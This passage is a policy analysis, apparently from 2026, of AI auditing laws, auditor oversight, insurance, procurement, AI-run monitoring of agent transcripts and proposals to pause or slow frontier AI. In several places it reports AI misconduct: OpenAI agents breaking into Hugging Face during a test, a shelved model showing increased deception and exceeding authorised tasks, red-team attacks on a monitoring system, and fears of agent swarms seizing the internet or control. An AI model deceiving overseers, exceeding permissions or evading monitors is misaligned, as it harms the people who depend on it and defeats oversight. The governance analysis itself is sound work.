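Under one proposal, the government sets an outcome for hiring software, such as a maximum gap between the selection rates of different groups. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome, and requires every vendor to use one. The regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete on price and method. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. A private regulator that found a better bias test could start using it within weeks, while changing a harmonised standard would require another round of drafting and consultation.

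The government has to be able to measure the outcome, which is much harder for rare disasters than for selection rates. Suppose a careless regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that they get through ten years without one is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

so the careless regulator would probably have the same clean record as a careful one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and for that it needs some of the expertise it lacked in the first place.

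Private regulators may also go easy on the clients who pay them. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. American regulators recognised certain agencies and built their ratings into financial rules, but the companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

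### California's verification laws

California adopted part of the idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

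The law does not require any company to hire an IVO, which is the main difference from Hadfield and Clark's scheme. It also gives companies little reason to volunteer, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that studies a model for other reasons may not have to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the public will be able to report misconduct, and that the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

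Amendments delayed and weakened AB 1405 before it became law. An earlier version would have opened the registry in January 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law opens the registry two years later and bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

Other states have started with different measures. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills, also describes laws in Illinois and Virginia.

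| Law | What it does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating IVOs; audits stay voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | Licensing bill possible in early 2027 |

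Illinois has created demand for auditors without creating a supply, and California has done the reverse. METR and others already do the kind of work Illinois requires, but they have far too few people. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) includes the objection that the Illinois law depends on a profession that does not exist, which overstates the shortage. California's laws could help buyers tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one, though not soon. The six companies in the White House accord are supposed to engage an auditor by 31 December 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria for a good one. If AI systems keep setting new capability records every 53 days, they will set about 16 between the signing of AB 1405 and the opening of its registry.

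The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports its argument that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits companies have undergone for similar purposes.

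Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. An October 2026 CalMatters report, republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, as saying that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." SB 813's ban on payment by results does not remove the pressure on evaluators to protect their access.

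California may soon make verification compulsory. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that Newsom chose Hadfield as one of four experts to advise on the next steps. The state's recommendations, released on 18 November, call for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. If the legislature makes audits compulsory before the agency has designated anyone, California will have the same problem as Illinois.

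### An auditor of auditors

Once audits are compulsory, a developer has a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Suppose a developer has weak safeguards, and each of five auditors would independently give it a passing report 20% of the time. If the developer can sound out all five before choosing, the chance that at least one would pass it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Adding more auditors makes this worse unless somebody checks their work.

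Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would write standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and accredit those that met them. It would inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine an auditor or revoke its accreditation. As a private body, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for inspectors.

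A rough calculation shows how much inspection is needed. An auditor that thinks only of money will stay honest if

r × d × F > g

where r is the share of audits that the body repeats, d is the chance that a repeat exposes a lenient audit, F is the penalty and g is what the auditor gains by being lenient. If leniency keeps a client worth $1 million, the body repeats 10% of audits and half of the repeats expose the problem, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. Few AI evaluators could pay that. If the body repeated half of all audits, a $4 million penalty would be enough, and losing accreditation could easily cost an auditor that much. With only about a dozen frontier developers, repeating half of their audits is affordable, at around $6 million a year if each costs $1 million. But the people who repeat the audits would have to come from the same small pool of specialists.

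The PCAOB's record is mixed. Congress created it in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, and it began inspections in 2003. Yet in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor still had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The overall rate is probably lower because inspectors concentrate on risky audits. Without the board, investors would not have known about these faults.

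The board has been much slower at writing standards. In 2003 it temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing standards, and did not replace the core ones on an auditor's general responsibilities until 2024. An AI version that slow would be useless for technical tests, so Brundage and colleagues want it to set lasting goals and let auditors change their methods as AI changes.

An oversight body can also fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, or of one government. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose funding it from several sources, putting many people from outside AI and auditing on its board, and letting more than one government appoint and remove members. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The order to CAISI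 to stop publishing its findings supports that preference.

The Trump administration considered something similar in July 2026. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes plans for an independent regulator with industry input, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The White House accord in September did not create such a regulator.

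Neither inspection nor accreditation changes who chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central organisation to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. If the organisation also assigned evaluators to developers, it would copy the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Developers would object to letting in a team they had not chosen, but letting them choose between two or three assigned teams would address most of that concern.

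### Insurance and public procurement

Insurers and government buyers can create demand for audits before a legislature requires them. An insurer might offer a hospital a lower premium if the hospital's AI model has passed an audit. The hospital would then prefer audited models, and developers would have a commercial reason to seek audits.

The saving on premiums has to justify the cost of the audit. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $100 million claim, and an audit leads to changes that halve that chance. The expected annual loss falls from $2 million to $1 million, so the insurer could cut the annual premium by up to $1 million. That would only just pay for an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels. An insurer that covers many users of the same model would have more to gain, because one audit reduces its losses on all of them.

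It is often unclear whether an ordinary business insurance policy covers harm caused by AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude such harm, and others sell special policies for it. New exclusions often need government approval, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject them quickly. They also want governments to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit AI cover.

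Insurance suits everyday errors better than catastrophes. To set a premium, an insurer needs past claims or some other way to estimate losses, and neither exists for a disaster that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is most plausible for the ordinary risks of using AI. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done less to improve companies' security than many had hoped.

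Public procurement can work faster, because an agency can often add an audit requirement to its next contract without waiting for a new law. The requirement could specify the assurance level, the risks to examine and the accreditation an auditor needs, with the strictest terms for health and defence. The United States already does this for cloud computing through a programme called FedRAMP, in which accredited outside assessors check the security of a cloud service before federal agencies use it. The programme created a market for assessors, but vendors have long complained that approval can take more than a year, by which time an AI model might be out of date.

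Procurement also leaves out developers that don't need the government's business. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has made selling products a low priority. Neither a hospital's insurer nor a defence ministry can put pressure on such a developer, so only a legal duty would constrain it.

### Rules that update themselves

Even a good audit requirement can become outdated before legislators revisit it. They can plan for this by giving the rule an expiry date, tying it to a measured capability, or letting a regulator amend its technical details.

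An expiry date forces legislators to review a rule, but if they miss the date, the rule disappears. A US law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks expired during a budget dispute in September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. Keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaces it is safer, but it removes much of the pressure to act.

A capability trigger adjusts the timing to the technology. If a rule calls for a review whenever the record on Epoch AI's index has risen by S points, and the record rises by G points a year, then

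time between reviews = 12 × S/G months

With S at 7 and G at its recent rate of 14, reviews would come every six months. If the speed of progress doubled, they would come every three months without any new decision, whereas under a fixed two-year schedule the record would rise 56 points between reviews. The reviewers would also have to work twice as fast, so a trigger needs a budget that grows with the number of reviews.

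The measure used as a trigger can cause problems. A recalculation of Epoch AI's index could set off a legal duty or cancel one. A benchmark with a maximum score stops working as a trigger once models reach that score, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 within months. A developer could avoid a trigger by testing its model badly. The NSA's secret hacking threshold makes this harder because the agency can choose and change its own tests, but outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, so at least one large developer accepts the principle.

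The most common method is to let a regulator change a law's details. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can amend that threshold itself. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. By comparison, the Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though EU lawmakers were in a hurry. California's approach is weaker. Each year from 2027, its Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, but the legislature has to pass them. SB 813 directs another agency to review its criteria for auditors "regularly" but sets no interval.

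A system of this kind has worked for flu vaccines for decades. The virus changes constantly, so the World Health Organization (WHO) announces each February which strains the next northern winter's vaccines should target. Manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccines, and vaccination begins around September. The WHO repeats the process each September for the southern hemisphere. Regulators keep the basic licence in place and approve each change of strain without requiring a new large trial.

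The choice of flu strains is sometimes wrong. In the winter of 2014–15, the main strain had changed by the time the vaccine arrived, and in the United States the vaccine reduced the risk of needing a doctor for flu by only about 19%. The WHO could not speed up production, but its fixed schedule meant the next vaccine had a new strain.

An AI regulator could keep a permanent legal duty separate from a technical list that it updates twice a year, as the WHO does for flu vaccines. For example, the law could require developers to test their models for hacking ability, and a public institute could publish the current tests every February and September. But the WHO relies on laboratories around the world that send it virus samples all year, and vaccine makers want the update because an outdated vaccine won't sell. AI developers share less information about their models and may prefer an old test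 that they know they can pass. The system would therefore need compulsory reporting and a permanent testing staff.

### Using AI to audit AI

More frequent reviews mean more records to read, and AI can read far more of them than people can. Suppose a developer has a million agent transcripts, 100 of which show serious violations. An AI that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could check all the flagged ones in about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, while reading the whole million would take about a century.

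This saves a great deal of work, but fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so tired reviewers may start to dismiss the flags. The first AI reader also misses the other ten violations. A second reader that independently missed 10% of violations would catch about nine of those ten. If both readers came from the same developer and tended to miss the same violations, the second might find nothing new.

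The rates in this example are invented because real ones are scarce. In July 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which AI agents looked for a hidden flaw that researchers had trained into a model. A single agent found the underlying cause 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Models have improved a lot since then, so current agents may do much better.

Accountants face the same issue but have more experience of auditing. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026). However, AI used in accounting reads invoices and contracts, while AI used to audit AI may be reading text written by another AI system, perhaps even a copy of itself.

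A language model's account is harder to trust when the model is assessing its own work or conduct. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those by other models and by people, even when human readers thought the summaries equally good. METR faced a more direct version of this problem when it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which copies of that model had taken part.

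An auditor could use a model from a different developer, but the company under audit may refuse to let a rival's system process its secrets. The auditor can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model will probably be several months behind the best closed models. This lag is acceptable for most logs but riskier for those of the newest and most capable agents, because a weaker monitor misses more. The safest arrangement at present is to use two unrelated models, test both on planted violations, and have people read a random sample of the transcripts that neither flagged.

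### What money can buy

Spending is the simplest way to add capacity, and the amounts are small for a government. Continuous audits of twelve frontier developers would need 72 to 216 people, as estimated earlier. At $500,000 per person per year, including pay, computing power and overheads, the audits would cost $36 million to $108 million a year. CAISI gets $10 million from taxpayers. The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies and stockbrokers. A similar fee on frontier developers could pay for their audits without an annual fight over the budget.

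Who pays registration fees also affects who does the audits. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors split that cost equally through registration fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university group might stop auditing. The state could avoid this by charging developers instead, or by paying part of the cost itself.

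Higher pay helps an institute recruit, but in the first year or two it mostly moves evaluators from one employer to another, such as from METR to a government job. To increase the number of evaluators, Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills and may welcome the income. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm may decline to audit the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit it could not afford.

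Money alone could close several gaps fairly quickly. It could pay for thorough tests of every important open-weight model, which testers can run without anyone's permission, and for staff at New York's regulator to look for missing bias audits. Britain's AISI showed that a government willing to pay can build a team between two generations of models.

Money cannot buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses; outsiders would need a legal right to it. Money also cannot quickly produce a valid test when researchers don't yet know what to measure. Extra staff would help Europe's standards committee write drafts and answer comments, but its members would still have to agree.

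### The case against acting fast

Rules adopted quickly can help the companies that are already ahead. A $1 million audit costs 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 5% for a start-up with $20 million. Large companies can also send more people to shape the details of the rules. SB 813 requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, and OpenAI supported both California laws. That support is a reason to check who can afford to comply, but it isn't evidence that the laws are bad, since a company may sincerely want better oversight. California's frontier law limits the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers.

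A rule written in haste can also target the wrong risk. When Newsom vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether people would use the model in high-risk settings. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, has a similar objection to general benchmarks. She points out that regulators test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient, and wants AI evaluations to be just as specific. A law that required one general test could take up scarce auditors' time with producing a score that is of very little use to a hospital.

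The veto delayed California's frontier AI law by only a year, and the later version was narrower and easier to pass. But delay can do more harm than that. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of the outside checks that might have caught the problem were still proposals.

How fast a government should move depends partly on how easily it can reverse a mistake. It can retrain staff or change a test within months. Legal protection is much harder to withdraw once companies have built their business around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. California left such a shield out of SB 813. A legislature that doubts its judgement can hire testers and secure their access now, then decide on pass marks and legal protection once it has their results.

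## Proposals to slow AI development and release

A government that can't finish its checks sooner can make developers wait for them. If a check takes L days and nobody may use the model for the first W days, then

lag = max(0, L − W)

A 60-day audit is 60 days late if the developer uses its new model immediately, but only 15 days late if the developer has to wait 45 days. Extra staff and faster procedures shorten the audit. Proposals to slow AI lengthen the wait, and they differ in what has to wait and for how long.

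### Four ways to make AI wait

| Measure | What it delays | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Sale of a model, and in some versions its internal use, until it passes a check | A government agency, or testers it licenses |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next one, for a fixed time | A government agency; for now, the developer itself |
| Limit on AI-driven research | Progress in general, by capping research computing power or the capability gained in a given time | A regulator that can track computing power |
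| General pause | Every model more capable than today's | National governments, under a treaty if several countries take part |

How long a release gate delays a model depends on the test the model must pass. A lenient test causes almost no delay, while a model that keeps failing may never reach customers. A waiting period ends on a fixed date, whatever testers have found. A law could combine the two, so that testers have time to work and a model that fails their tests can't be released.

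Neither measure would necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Only requirements that had to be met before internal tests, as well as before release, could have stopped it.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that a government can slow AI without setting any safety standard, simply to give defenders and legislators time to react. He considers caps on research computing power easy to agree on but also easy to game. A developer could, for example, record research runs as customer service. A fixed cap would also lose its effect. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a developer that lost half its research computing power would make up the difference in

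12 × ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 4.6 months

It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because the cap would also slow the research that produces these savings.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

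The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it does not ask for a slowdown itself. It had 1,171 signatures in one early count and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. OpenAI was cautious in its own statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the letter, sounded more urgent by September. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

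Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI; he says this has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier developer, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Some of the limits would need government help, because agreements between competitors to hold back can break antitrust law.

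In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait.

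In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power. He expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle hard cases, but he still prefers it to letting companies judge their own risks.

The plan's prospects in Washington are poor for now. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic. Many members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Voters are more favourable. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans want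 safety guardrails for AI, although people who want guardrails may not want a slowdown.

### Which checks fit into 60 to 90 days

The time that recent checks took gives a rough idea of what testers could finish during Amodei's waiting period.

| Check | Time | Done in 14 days? | In 60? | In 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first published tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Within 2 weeks of its announcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
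| METR's attack on part of Anthropic's monitoring system | 3 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, from agreement to report | 4 weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | 6 weeks, planned | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's new test for agents that exceed their permissions | About 2 months | No | Barely | Yes |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months, planned | No | No | No |
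| Final stage of building ARC-AGI-3 | About 8 months | No | No | No |
| EN 18286, the EU's first harmonised AI standard | 41 months | No | No | No |

Sixty days is enough to run existing tests, attack a monitoring system and write up the results. Extending the wait to 90 days mainly helps when testers have to build something new. Neither period is long enough to develop a new benchmark or standard, so those have to be ready before the model is. If Apollo started its four-month assessment on the first day of a 90-day wait, it would finish about a month after the wait ended.

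Fourteen days is too short for much beyond automated tests, and even AISI may have had a head start. A waiting period also would not fix a shortage of evaluators or a test that measures the wrong thing. Without enough evaluators, most models would go unexamined during the 60 days.

### How much time a wait would gain

A 60-day wait does not delay AI progress by 60 days, because the developer can carry on with its previous model. If the old model makes research go a times as fast as people alone would, and the new one b times as fast, a wait of W days costs the developer

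time lost = W × (1 − a/b)

Suppose a is 2 and b is 2.5. In 60 days with the old model, the developer does as much research as it could have done in 48 days with the new one, so it loses 12 days. It loses time again with each later model, and the delays add up.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Lifland estimated the total delay to two earlier milestones under Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days and under the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

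| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The estimates agree partly because both rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

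Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that his proposal would gain about a third of a year. At the same rate, gaining a whole year would require waiting about 174 days. The real figure would probably be higher, because the gain per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days in the 14-day case to 2.1 in the 60-day case. Amodei's proposal allows for such an extension, but a regulator would have to be willing to impose it.

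### The case for a longer pause

Advocates of a longer pause think even two extra years would be too few. Lifland argues that people need many years to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would also show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

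The argument for acting now depends on forecasts that very capable AI will arrive soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI it would rather rely on than its entire human research staff. They revised their forecasts after METR's study of the acceleration at Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, concludes that a pause or aggressive slowdown may be needed within 6 to 12 months. He recommends lobbying the companies and California, because he expects the federal government to act only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could seize control within a similar period and wants a pause until alignment and security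 are much better.

These forecasts change quickly. Before METR's report, the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave only even odds of such a system before 2029. But if the new dates are roughly right, a standard or licensing scheme started in 2027 will be finished too late to matter.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States.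 R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He also thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says researchers can learn much more from today's models. This partly supports advocates of a pause, since researchers could still study those models during one. But nobody knows how much today's models reveal about a superintelligence, and if they reveal very little, researchers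 could spend a long pause on the wrong problems.

### Delays that companies have chosen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The news came out on 28 September, the day before OpenAI signed the White House accord.

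OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product because of a safety test, so its internal release gate can work. OpenAI lost little, however, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. ARC Prize's results for those two models are 76 days apart, which is within the usual range for OpenAI's releases. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons for caution. After July's break-in, another incident involving a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests would have been very hard to defend in court.

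Anthropic's latest steps also require little sacrifice. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. It has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though he thinks the estimate is slightly low. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days almost absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total, even if all research stopped during each one.

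Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors might react differently to a longer delay, particularly if customers left for a competitor. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them wait, but each gains by going ahead while the others wait and loses badly by waiting alone. Voluntary delays are therefore likely to stay short unless a law or an agreement also binds competitors.

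### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argues that a leading company wants rules that would hold back its rivals. In October, he had already objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

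Some people who disagree with Sacks about regulation share his suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favours regulating AI but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing down. Leo Fan, the founder of a computing start-up, told the Miami Herald that a pause that only a few labs could carry out would start to look like a "competitive moat".

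Sacks is right about the threshold. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, by outside estimates, and more small companies will pass that level as computing power gets cheaper. A higher threshold combined with a revenue test, as in California's law, would largely solve that problem.

The charge of regulatory capture fits the waiting period less well. A wait that applies only to models significantly beyond the current frontier slows the leader most and lets followers catch up. A company seeking capture would also want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected it from lawsuits. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Because Anthropic may still benefit from its plan, there is good reason for someone outside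 the company to write the bill.

Another answer, from Sacks, is that companies worried about the pace can slow down themselves. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) quotes Sacks's September reply to Amodei: "go ahead, you guys are the frontier". Anthropic has since slowed down for 14 days, but it is unlikely to go much further alone because of the prisoner's dilemma.

### China and open-weight models

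In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and warned about China. His objection has some weight. If a 60-day rule delayed American developers by 126 days and nothing slowed Chinese ones, it would erase nearly all of the 133-day lead that closed models had over China's Kimi K3. The lead would shrink over several generations of models, so Congress could notice the loss early and shorten the wait. Open-weight models also weaken release gates, since holding back a closed model does little good once people can download an equally capable one.

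Amodei replies that the United States can slow China in other ways. He supports three bills on AI chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough for Congress to restrict AI whether or not China agrees. Both arguments are reasonable for a wait of two or three months, but they would not justify a pause of many years by the United States alone. Lifland accepts this, since he makes a long pause depend on a deal with China.

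### Lost benefits

Delay also postpones whatever good AI will do. Amodei, who hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 345,000 more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would kill about 23,000 times as many, so the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than one in 23,000.

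That calculation assumes that progress would resume after a pause. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that it might not. Huge investment drives today's progress, and investors might not come back if a pause broke the momentum. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of chips, and humanity might never develop superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

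Nobody can promise that investment would return after an open-ended pause, which is a serious objection to one. The objection hardly applies to a waiting period, because developers could keep training and selling models. In a related argument for a moderate slowdown, Leicht warns that if AI advances faster than the government can respond, politicians may take control of the whole industry, which could greatly delay AI's benefits.

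### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quotes a sceptic who calls a slowdown "literally impossible". Within one company, a waiting period looks fairly easy to check, because embedded evaluators could read the access logs to see which model each research team uses. A developer could still avoid the rule by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait.

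A cap on research is harder to verify because it depends on compute accounting, which is not yet mature. Verification between rival countries is harder still. Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes this condition as extremely complex arms control. The hardware for checking such an agreement is also immature. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its existing talks on AI with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines. The employees' letter includes much the same request. Even people who oppose a slowdown today have reason to support this work, because a government without verification tools would have only crude options in an emergency, such as shutting down a lab.

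### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

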